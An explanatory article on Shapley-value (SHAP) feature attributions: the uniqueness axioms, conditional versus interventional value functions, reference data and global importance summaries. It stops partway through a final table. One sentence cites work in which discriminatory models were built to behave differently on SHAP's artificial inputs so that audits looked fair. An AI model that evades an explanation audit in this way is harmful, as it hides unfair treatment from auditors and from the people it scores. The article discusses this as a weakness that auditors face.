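# Global importance from Shapley attributions: what the axioms guarantee and what an audit of AI decisions can miss

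## How a Shapley attribution explains one decision

A Shapley attribution is a signed number that measures how much one feature of a case moved a model's prediction for that case away from the model's average prediction. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Researchers later applied the rule to statistical models, treating the features as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The name now covers a family of methods and the software that computes them.

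The models discussed here assign scores to people. A bank's model, for example, takes facts about a loan applicant, such as income, existing debt and the number of late payments, and estimates the probability of default. Each of those facts is a feature. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how it uses each feature by looking at the weights. Many scoring models instead add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the features, and reading the trees one by one reveals very little about what drives the score.

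An auditor in a bank's risk department or at a regulator has to find out what a model based its decision on. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that Shapley values were the most common kind of feature-importance explanation in use. One firm in the study supplied explanations to lenders. Before a credit-risk model went live, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley attributions to check that it relied on the features a human would use for the same task. Customer support staff could also see the attributions as percentages, for example that age accounted for 55% of a decision.

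### From a model to a game

Shapley's rule requires knowing what any subset of the participants would have produced without the others. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a company whose profit depends on which employees work that day. If we know the profit for every combination of employees, we can calculate how much it rises when one employee joins a given group of colleagues. That rise is the employee's marginal contribution to the group, and the employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all groups of colleagues.

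Most scoring models require a value for every feature and return nothing useful for an applicant whose income is on file but whose debts are missing. The analyst therefore has to supply a value function, a rule that defines the model's prediction when only some features are known. Analysts commonly hold the known features at the person's actual values, fill in the unknown ones with many plausible replacements, and average the model's outputs. $v(S)$ denotes this average when $S$ is the set of known features. With nothing known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction, and with everything known, $v$ is the prediction the person actually received.

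Now let the features become known one at a time, in some order. Each arrival changes $v$ by the feature's marginal contribution to the set already known, and the changes together lead from the average prediction to the actual one. A different order will usually split the same total differently. The Shapley attribution of feature $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over every possible order:

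$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\pi$ runs over all $d!$ orderings, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the ordering $\pi$. Many papers print a version that runs over sets instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

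where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The two formulas are equal, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the counting argument. To make the members of $S$ come exactly before $i$, arrange them in any of $|S|!$ ways, place $i$, then arrange the remaining features in any of $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways. The fraction in the second formula is thus the share of orderings in which $i$ arrives right after $S$. With three features there are six orderings. A feature comes first in two of them and last in two, so its contribution to the empty set has a weight of one third, as does its contribution to the other two features together. Its contribution to each single other feature has a weight of one sixth.

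### Fever and cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses the example of a disease-risk model with two features, fever and cough, each present or absent. The model outputs 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is a quarter of 80, or 20. A patient with both symptoms scores 80, so the attributions to fever and cough must add up to 60, the difference between that score and the average.

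The value function $v$ is 20 when neither feature is known. When only the fever is known, $v$ is 40, because half of the patients with a fever also cough and score 80, and the other half score 0. By the same reasoning, $v$ is 40 when only the cough is known. When both are known, $v$ is 80. The two features can be ordered in two ways.

| Order in which the features become known | Contribution of fever | Contribution of cough |
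|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

Each symptom receives 30 of the 60 points. In either ordering, the symptom added second gets twice as many points as the first, because the high score requires both. A method that used only one ordering would therefore credit the two symptoms unequally, although they play the same part in the model. The Saabas method, an older technique for trees, has this defect because it follows the order of the tree's splits.

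Lundberg, Erion and Lee also showed the model to 34 people, recruited online without regard to expertise in machine learning, and asked them to apportion the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split of 30 and 30. A smaller group gave more to fever, the first question in the tree, and a still smaller one gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. This is modest support for the equal split, since the test involved one very simple and symmetrical model.

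The 30 is the fever's share of a gap, not a forecast of what happens if the fever goes away. Without the fever, this patient's score drops from 80 to 0. A loan applicant who treated an attribution as the gain to expect from changing one feature could be badly wrong in the same way.

### When features are correlated

Fever and cough are independent in this model's population, so knowing one gives no information about the other. Features of real people are seldom independent. For example, income is correlated with education, and waist size with weight. When features are correlated, the analyst has two main ways to fill in the unknown ones, and they lead to different attributions.

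The conditional value function averages over the values that the unknown features take among people who share the known ones. The interventional value function draws the unknown features from a sample of people without regard to the known ones. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the person's features and $X$ the features of a randomly drawn person, the two definitions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\right], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

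where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. With independent features the two coincide.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows that the conditional and interventional value functions can give substantially different attributions. For example, a model might have two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, with both values equally common. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. For a person with two 1s, the prediction is 1 and the average is ½, so the features divide a difference of ½. Under the conditional value function, learning the second feature reveals the first, so $v$ rises from ½ to 1. The second feature therefore contributes ½ when it is added first and nothing when it is added last. Its attribution is ¼, although the model never uses it, and the first feature gets the other ¼. Under the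 interventional value function, fixing the second feature at 1 still lets the first vary as before, so $v$ stays at ½. The second feature contributes nothing in either order, and the first receives the full ½.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. Their argument is causal. The numbers fed into the algorithm cause its output, so an attribution should reflect what would happen if someone set one of those numbers by hand, however the corresponding facts in the world are related. This reverses the original justification of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined the attributions with the conditional value function and used the interventional one as an approximation that assumes independent features. On the causal view, the approximation was correct all along, and efforts to improve on it made the attributions worse.

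The interventional version, however, evaluates the model on people who cannot exist. In the example above, it has to feed in a 0 together with a 1, which never occurs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general, and that the analyst should decide whether the attributions are meant to reflect the model or the correlations in the data. They tested both versions on a model of loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and, in that order, set up to ten of them to their averages. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's interventional attribution is its weight times its distance from the average.

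Their other experiment had the opposite result. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and trained a linear model that tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the true 40, because credit spread to relevant genes that the model had dropped.

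An auditor may need either the conditional or the interventional version. Chen and colleagues also trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The conditional attributions gave credit to body mass index, which was not among the model's inputs but correlates with them. That credit would be misleading as an account of which features the model uses, but it would be useful to an auditor who suspects that a model without ethnicity among its inputs still tracks ethnicity through a proxy, a feature such as postcode that carries information about it. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) write in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that the interventional version is more widely used because sampling from conditional distributions is difficult.

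### The choice of reference data

Whichever value function the analyst picks, the replacement values must come from a sample of people, called the reference data or background data. This sample determines the average prediction from which the attributions start, so changing the sample changes what the attributions explain.

Suppose the fever-and-cough model and the patient stay the same, but the reference data now come from a fever clinic, where every patient has a fever and half of them cough. The average output is now 40. Learning that the patient has a fever doesn't change $v$, because everyone in the reference data has one. Learning of the cough raises $v$ from 40 to 80, whether we learn it before or after the fever. Fever therefore receives 0 and cough receives 40.

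Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found the same effect with a neural network that predicts death within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex contributed heavily to his prediction. When they compared him with other older men, sex contributed nothing, age contributed less, and physical activity contributed much more, because being active is more unusual among older men than in the general population. The second comparison is natural for an epidemiologist, but it would be useless to an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats men and women differently, because an all-male sample hides any effect of sex.

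The sign of an attribution can also depend on the reference group, so an attribution is incomplete unless that group is stated. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) examined one borrower who had defaulted although a credit model had given a score near the middle of the range. Compared with all applicants, or with only those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important feature. Compared with other defaulters, the number of serious late payments and the share of available credit in use were more important than income, and the attribution for the share of credit in use changed sign. They recommend the comparison with defaulters here because the bank wants to know why the model failed to identify this borrower as one. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues more generally that the reference data should be chosen explicitly, not treated as a technical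 detail of the software.

### From single decisions to a bar chart

An auditor who wants to know what drives a model as a whole usually uses a global summary, which gives each feature one number computed from its attributions across many predictions. The usual summary is the mean absolute attribution, the average size of a feature's attributions, ignoring their signs. If income moved three applicants' scores by +12, −8 and +4 points, its mean absolute attribution is 24 divided by 3, or 8. The software draws one bar per feature, with the longest at the top, and measures the bars in the units of the model's output. A bar of length 8 means that income moved scores up or down by 8 points on average. In a mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues trained on health-survey data from 9,932 people, age ranked first. Such rankings are common. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues reported in *Summarize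 with Caution* (2021) that all ten developers in a 2020 interview study used them somewhere in their work. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) uses mean absolute attributions to rank the features of a model that scores job advertisements for the risk of labour exploitation.

### Exact and sampled attributions

A chart like this requires a separate set of attributions for every person in the sample, so the amount of computation matters. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets of features in the Shapley formula. Twenty features give more than a million sets, and Sarpong and Commey note that exact calculation from the formula is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features.

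Tree models are the main exception, because an algorithm can use their branching structure to compute exact Shapley values without listing every set of features. In Lundberg, Erion and Lee's test, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. The calculation is even simpler for linear models under the interventional value function, where a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

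For other kinds of model, the software has to estimate the attributions, for example by averaging the marginal contributions over a random sample of orderings. The estimates scatter around the true value, and halving the typical error takes about four times as many orderings. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues calculated in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that low-noise estimates of this general-purpose kind would have taken almost two days of processor time for one kidney-disease dataset with 333 features.

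"Exact" here refers only to the arithmetic. The tree software offers an interventional value function and one that approximates the conditional value function from how many training cases go down each branch. When features are correlated, the two options give different exact attributions for the same model and applicant.

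## What the axioms guarantee for a single prediction

The patient with both fever and cough scores 60 points above the average, and those points could be divided between the two symptoms in many ways. The argument for giving each symptom 30 rests on axioms, which are properties that a fair division should have. Game theorists have proved that only one rule has all of them. The axioms are about games, so they apply directly to the value function the analyst built, and to the model only through that function. Most of the disputes below come from this gap between the two.

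### The axioms

Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the attribution that a rule gives to feature $i$ under the value function $v$. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists five axioms for such a rule. In the table, $S$ is any set of features that excludes the features named next to it.

| Axiom | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | (always) | $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ |
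| Symmetry | $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ | $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ |
| Dummy | $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ | $\phi_i(v) = 0$ |
| Linearity | $v = a\,u + b\,w$ | $\phi_i(v) = a\,\phi_i(u) + b\,\phi_i(w)$ |
| Consistency | $v'(S\cup\{i\}) - v'(S) \ge v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$ for every $S$ | $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$ |

Efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If an applicant's predicted risk of default is 12% and the average is 5%, the attributions add up to 7 percentage points. Efficiency alone does not determine how to divide those points among the features, since a rule that gave all 7 to one feature would also satisfy it.

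Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that add the same amount to every set of other features, as fever and cough do. A model can treat two features alike without meeting this condition, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows with a model that adds two independent features. Suppose a model gives one point for a fever and one for a cough, and that 10% of people have a fever and 50% a cough. For a patient with both, fever receives 0.9 and cough 0.5, because having the rarer symptom puts the patient further from the average.

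The dummy axiom gives a zero attribution to a feature that adds nothing to any set of features. Lundberg and Lee replaced it with missingness, a much weaker property. They mark each feature of a case 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing, and missingness requires a zero attribution only for the missing features. A loan applicant with a complete file has no missing features, so missingness doesn't restrict that applicant's attributions. By itself, it would not stop a rule from giving a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model doesn't use.

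Linearity means that if a bank averages the scores of two models, an applicant's attributions for the average score are the averages of the attributions for the two separate scores, as long as the features, reference data and type of value function stay the same. The tree software relies on linearity when it computes attributions for each tree and adds them up.

The consistency axiom, which game theorists call monotonicity, requires that if a model changes so that each of a feature's marginal contributions at an input stays the same or increases, the feature's attribution at that input must not decrease.

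### Two uniqueness theorems

Shapley's original 1953 axioms were symmetry, linearity and a third that combines efficiency with dummy. Under the third axiom, if nobody outside a group adds anything to the proceeds, its members share all the proceeds. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states the theorem that the formula given earlier is the only rule satisfying all three axioms.

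The fever-and-cough model shows why there is no room for another rule. For the patient with both symptoms, the value function breaks up into simple pieces:

$$v(S) = 20 + 20\,[\text{fever}\in S] + 20\,[\text{cough}\in S] + 20\,[\text{both}\in S]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The constant is the average prediction and isn't divided between the symptoms. In the piece that adds 20 when fever is known, cough is a dummy, so fever gets all 20. Cough gets 20 from the next piece in the same way. The last piece contributes only when both symptoms are known. They are interchangeable in it, so efficiency and symmetry give them 10 each. By linearity, we can add the attributions from the pieces, which gives each symptom 30. Every value function can be split like this in exactly one way, with one piece for each set of features, so the axioms fully determine the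 attributions.

In 1985 the game theorist Peyton Young proved, without assuming linearity or dummy, that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and consistency. The proof can use the same pieces. If a feature has the same marginal contributions in two games, applying consistency in both directions shows that its attribution is the same in both. Deleting a piece that does not involve the feature therefore leaves its attribution unchanged, so we can find that attribution from a game with fewer pieces. Features that belong to every piece are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal attributions, and efficiency fixes their sum once the other features' attributions are known. Starting from the game with no pieces and adding one at a time, we can determine every attribution this way.

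An auditor looking at one decision has one game, whereas both theorems describe rules that apply to all games. For Shapley's version, *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the axioms determine the answer even if they hold only for the game in question, its subgames (the same game with some players left out), and the sums and differences of these.

Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's theorem to machine learning. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature present, a class that includes six earlier methods. One of these is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of a case. They proved that, once the analyst has chosen how to represent missing features, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They concluded that any other method in the class violates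 local accuracy or consistency. They also derived the weights on the altered copies that make LIME's regression return the Shapley values.

### Symmetry cannot be left out

Symmetry is absent from that list of three properties because Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency implied it, but it does not. A rule that always adds fever first and cough second, whatever the model, satisfies efficiency and consistency but violates symmetry. For our patient, it gives fever 20 and cough 40, which add up to 60, as efficiency requires. The rule is consistent because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall unless one of the feature's marginal contributions falls.

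Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample of this kind in which the model multiplies three features. Each feature equals 1 for the person in question and 0 for nearly everyone else. The Shapley values are about one third each, while the fixed order gives almost all the credit to the last feature. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives another counterexample and traces the error to a step in the 2017 proof that exchanges two features, which already requires symmetry.

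The thesis also identifies a mistake in the formula printed with the 2017 theorem. In an example with three features, one of them missing, the printed formula gives attributions of ½, ½ and 0, which add up to 1 instead of 2. The 2018 paper on tree models prints the formula correctly. If symmetry were restored for missing features as well as present ones, a present feature that is interchangeable with a missing one would also have to receive zero, and efficiency could fail. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to present features and proves that, together with local accuracy and missingness, they uniquely determine the Shapley values.

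These corrections do not change the attributions that the software computes, but they undermine one argument for it. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues reasoned that the Saabas method must violate consistency because it does not average over all orderings. However, the fixed-order rule is consistent even though it does not average over orderings either. The Saabas method does violate consistency, but this is because its ordering follows the splits of the tree and can therefore change when the model does.

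### When a cough alone adds ten points

Consistency mattered in practice because the standard importance measures for tree models lacked it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) illustrated this in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* with a modified version of the fever-and-cough model, and their 2018 paper with Gabriel Erion extended the comparison to more methods. The modified version adds 10 points to the original output whenever the patient has a cough. The output is therefore 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise, and the average is 25.

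For the patient with both symptoms, knowing only the fever gives $v = 45$, and knowing only the cough gives $v = 50$. Fever contributes 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its attribution is still 30. Cough contributes 25 or 45, so its attribution rises from 30 to 35. Linearity gives the same result faster, because the modified model is the original plus a small model that outputs 10 for a cough and 0 otherwise. Half of all patients cough, so the small model's average output is 5, and cough's attribution in it is 10 − 5 = 5. Fever is a dummy in the small model, so its attribution there is 0.

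Tree-building software chooses the split that reduces the error most. In the original model, fever and cough tie, and the software splits on fever first. In the modified model, it splits on cough first. This change in order distorts three older measures. The Saabas method follows the patient down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. Gain adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the mean squared error over all patients. Split count is the number of times the tree splits on a feature. The table gives the results for four equal-sized groups of patients whose true scores match the model's outputs.

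| Measure | Fever, original model | Cough, original model | Fever, modified model | Cough, modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution, patient with both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas, patient with both | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Gain, all patients | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cough matters more in the modified model, yet its score falls on all three older measures and drops below fever's. For example, the gain for cough is 800 when it is the second split and 625 when it is the first. The split counts include one split in each tree that appears to separate patients with equal scores. Lundberg and colleagues explain that rounding hid small differences between these scores, which were enough for the software to keep the split.

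The criticism was serious at the time because XGBoost, scikit-learn and the gbm package, all widely used for tree models, reported gain by default. Two global measures, mean absolute attribution and permutation importance, did rank cough above fever in the modified model. Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among people. Lundberg and colleagues' implementation of Shapley attributions for trees soon became part of XGBoost and of LightGBM, a similar package.

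The 2018 study of 34 people adds little to the case for consistency, because the participants saw only the original model. The same paper included a test on a larger model, which scored the sentiment of tweets about airlines using 1,686 word features. For each of 2,928 test tweets, the researchers took the word feature that a method rated most negative and replaced its value with the value from another random tweet. Shapley attributions produced the largest total rise in sentiment. This is evidence that they find influential words better than the Saabas method does. However, the change in score from replacing one feature while keeping the others is a marginal contribution of the kind that Shapley values average, which gives them an advantage in this test.

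### What the consistency axiom compares

The consistency axiom compares one feature's attribution at one input under two models. If the feature's marginal contribution to every set of other features is at least as large in the second model as in the first, its attribution must be at least as large too. Two models that a bank trains on different years of data will rarely meet this condition. A feature's contributions will usually rise for some sets and fall for others, and the axiom then allows its attribution to move either way.

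Contributions can also be negative. Suppose an applicant's high income lowers the predicted risk by 10 points, whichever other features are known. After the bank retrains the model, high income lowers the risk by only 2 points. Every marginal contribution of income has risen from −10 to −2, and so has its attribution, although the model now relies on income less. The axiom is usually summarized as covering a model that "relies more on a feature", but this is accurate only for contributions that raise the score. The mean absolute attribution ignores signs, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

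A model's greater sensitivity to a feature also doesn't guarantee a higher attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the models $\sqrt{x} + y$ and $x + y$, where $x$ takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, independently of $y$. The second model responds more strongly to $x$ throughout this range. But for a person with $x = 2$, the attribution of $x$ falls from about 0.03 to 0, because 2 is exactly the average of $x$, whereas $\sqrt{2}$ is slightly above the average of $\sqrt{x}$. The axiom still holds because its condition concerns marginal contributions measured from the average, and at this input the contribution of $x$ is smaller in the second model.

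To compare two features under the same model, we also need symmetry. Symmetry and consistency together guarantee that if one feature adds at least as much as another to every set containing neither, its attribution is at least as high. So cough must rank at or above fever in the modified model, where knowing only the cough takes $v$ to 50 and knowing only the fever takes it to 45. If one feature adds more on its own and the other adds more in combination, their order depends on the weights in the Shapley formula.

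Consistency does not determine which of two people a feature mattered more to, and it implies nothing about averages over a population. It is also unrelated to whether the model is right. If coughs were medically irrelevant to the disease, the cough would still get 35 points in the modified model, which would accurately reflect the model's mistaken reliance on it.

The sign of an attribution can mislead someone who wants to change a score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the feature's attribution is +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score, but the score is already at its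 maximum and any change in $x$ would lower it.

### A different unique answer for each value function

The uniqueness theorems assume a fixed value function $v$, and the axioms do not determine which $v$ to use. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason for choosing a particular method. Researchers have applied the Shapley formula to several value functions, citing the same axioms each time, and obtained very different attributions.

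They mainly criticize the conditional value function, which can credit a feature the model never uses, as Janzing and colleagues' example with two identical features showed. Sundararajan and Najmi found that this problem gets worse when data are sparse. Suppose an analyst estimates $v$ by averaging over people in the data who match the applicant exactly on the known features. If each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, such as an income to the cent or an exact account balance, then knowing any one feature identifies the applicant and makes $v$ equal to the actual prediction. The first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. In a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, seven of the ten features had a weight of zero, but this version of the conditional method still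 gave them nonzero attributions. Counting people with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the unused features carry information about the people in the data and so do make marginal contributions to $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that the axioms hold for $v$, but object that users want them to hold for the model. An auditor could see a large attribution for a protected attribute that plays no part in the model and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

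They also report that conditional attributions violate linearity, but their example depends on changing the set of features between games. One model returns $y^2$ and the other returns $x$. When $y$ is the only feature in the first model's game, it receives all 22.5 points by which that model's prediction for this person exceeds its average. In the game for the sum of the two models, which includes both features, $y$ receives 13.25. If all three games include both features, $y$ receives 11.25 under the first model and 2 under the second, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. An analyst combining models should therefore use the same features throughout.

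Kumar and colleagues show how much that list affects the attributions. Suppose the hospital adds a column for a high thermometer reading that always agrees with the fever column. Under the conditional value function, the original model's attributions for the patient with both symptoms change as follows.

| | Cough | Fever | Thermometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra column | 30 | 30 | – |
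| With the extra column | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

No patient's score has changed, but fever has lost more than half its points, and the two duplicate columns together have less than fever had alone. This is because cough contributes more when the fever is known, and it now follows a column revealing the fever in two thirds of the orderings, up from half. In an audit for discrimination, one of the duplicates might be a protected attribute and the other an innocuous-looking proxy. Two auditors who disagreed about whether to count the proxy would then report different figures for the protected attribute.

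The interventional value function avoids this difficulty. If the model doesn't use the thermometer column, that column receives zero and the other attributions stay at 30. But if another model uses the thermometer column instead of the fever column, thermometer receives 30 and fever receives zero, even though the two models give every real patient the same score. The interventional method can only distinguish the models by running them on inputs that no real patient would produce, such as a fever with a normal thermometer reading.

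Kumar and colleagues illustrate such impossible inputs with a model whose features are $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product, $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If the first two are held at one person's values and the third is drawn from somebody else, the third almost never equals the product of the first two. A credit model that uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income has the same problem. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but those outputs still enter the attributions. Someone can also exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that SHAP software generates, so that the attributions looked fair. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22".

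### Replies to the objections

Some defenders regard credit for an unused feature as an advantage. Kumar and colleagues attribute this view to Adler and others, whose 2018 work on indirect influence measures the information in a feature by trying to predict it from the rest. Such credit can help expose a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods. Covert and colleagues likewise write that importance for unused features may sometimes be desirable. However, the approximately conditional option in the tree software, as Kumar and colleagues point out, gives no credit to a feature that none of the trees use, so an auditor looking for an omitted attribute will not find it that way.

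*The Explanation Game* takes the interventional side and treats credit for a feature the model doesn't use as a paradox. Sundararajan and Najmi go further by replacing the reference data with a single reference case, whose values stand in for all unknown features. They call the result Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only method satisfying a list of axioms about the model itself, including dummy, linearity and symmetry. Another axiom on the list requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Averaging Baseline Shapley over many reference cases gives the interventional attributions, which still satisfy dummy and linearity.

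Even for a single prediction, the choice of axioms determines which method is the unique one that satisfies them. The same paper derives a second method, Integrated Gradients, by replacing the requirement about rising features with one about proportional shares. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference case to the actual one. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a reference case of zeros and a person with values 5 and 1, Baseline Shapley divides the score of 216 into 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36.

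A third proposal, made by Frye and others in 2019, gives up symmetry. Analysts who know which features cause which would count only the orderings that place causes before effects. A fever causes the high thermometer reading, so the reading would always come after the fever and receive no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies.

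Kumar and colleagues also criticise linearity, which they call additivity, quoting a game theory textbook's remark that it is "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Unless every feature is known, $v$ is zero, so all features receive equal attributions even if one value is far larger than the others. But linearity does not cause this result. The features are interchangeable in the game, so efficiency and symmetry alone force an equal split. The information about their sizes is lost when the analyst constructs $v$. Rejecting linearity is also not enough to avoid the Shapley value, because by Young's theorem efficiency, symmetry and consistency together imply it.

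Lundberg and Lee stated their uniqueness theorem for a given way of representing missing features. Read this way, uniqueness is not meaningless, as critics charge, because the theorem rules out other divisions of the same game once the analyst has justified the value function. But the theorem cannot justify the value function itself. Sarpong and Commey accept this limit when they call the value function often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis, and they recommend that every study state the assumptions behind its attributions.

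Researchers have also looked for value functions between the conditional and interventional ones, as in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022). *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the interventional approach to inputs that resemble real data. Such proposals can reduce reliance on impossible cases, but the analyst must then decide which cases are realistic.

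## How individual attributions are combined into one number

For a chosen value function, computing Shapley attributions for several thousand loan applicants produces a table of signed numbers, with one row per applicant and one column per feature. A global summary reduces each column to a single number. The axioms apply to each row separately. Whether they also hold for the summary depends on the formula that combines each column, and several fail under the usual formula.

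### Three formulas

Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ for person $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote the average over the people in the table. The signed mean $M_i$, the mean absolute attribution $A_i$ and the root mean square $R_i$ are

$$M_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i(X)\right], \qquad A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\phi_i(X)|\,\right], \qquad R_i = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i(X)^2\right]}$$

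In the signed mean, positive and negative attributions offset each other. The mean absolute attribution and the root mean square both remove the signs, but the root mean square gives more weight to large attributions because it squares each attribution before averaging. It is never smaller than the mean absolute attribution, and the two are equal only if all of a feature's attributions have the same absolute value.

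In *CIMLA*, Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023) describe the mean absolute attribution as the common choice but use the root mean square in a tool that looks for differences in gene regulation between healthy and diseased cells. They justify this using linear models with independent features, where a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from its average. The root mean square is then the absolute value of the weight times the feature's standard deviation. For features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, this is the absolute value of the weight, which analysts already use to rank features in linear models.

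The mean absolute attribution and the root mean square can rank features differently. Suppose a linear credit model adds 40 points of risk for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have, and 4 points for renting a home, which half of them do. The mean absolute attribution is about 0.8 for bankruptcy and 2 for renting, so renting ranks higher. Bankruptcy ranks higher by root mean square, which is about 4 for bankruptcy and 2 for renting. Some analysts instead report the range of a feature's attributions, or how often it is among a person's top three features.

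Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, objects to using any such average as a measure of importance. His example is a student's average grade, in which each course is weighted by its credits. The credits are the course's importance. A course has a positive or negative influence on a student's average only in comparison with other students, and attributions measure this influence.

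A feature can strongly influence a model's output and still have low global importance. If nearly all students get the same grade in the course with the most credits, that course's mean absolute attribution is close to zero. An auditor might not mind, because a feature that is the same for everyone cannot explain why the bank accepted one applicant and rejected another. But the length of a bar depends on both how strongly the model responds to a feature and how much the feature varies in the sample, and the chart doesn't separate the two.

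### All four patients

So far, the fever-and-cough example has covered only the patient with both symptoms. A global summary must also include the other three patients. An absent symptom also gets an attribution, because its absence is a known fact about the patient.

The original model gives the patient with a fever and no cough a score of 0. If the fever becomes known first, $v$ rises from 20 to 40, then falls to 0 when the absence of cough becomes known. If the absence of cough becomes known first, $v$ falls from 20 to 0 and stays there when the fever becomes known. Fever therefore contributes 20 or 0, an average of 10, and cough contributes −40 or −20, an average of −30. The two attributions add up to −20, which is this patient's score minus the average score.

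The table gives the attributions for all four patients, who are equally common. The modified model adds 10 points for a cough.

| | Original model: score | Fever | Cough | Modified model: score | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 80 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 35 |
| Fever only | 0 | 10 | −30 | 0 | 10 | −35 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | 10 | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −15 |
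| **Signed mean** | | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
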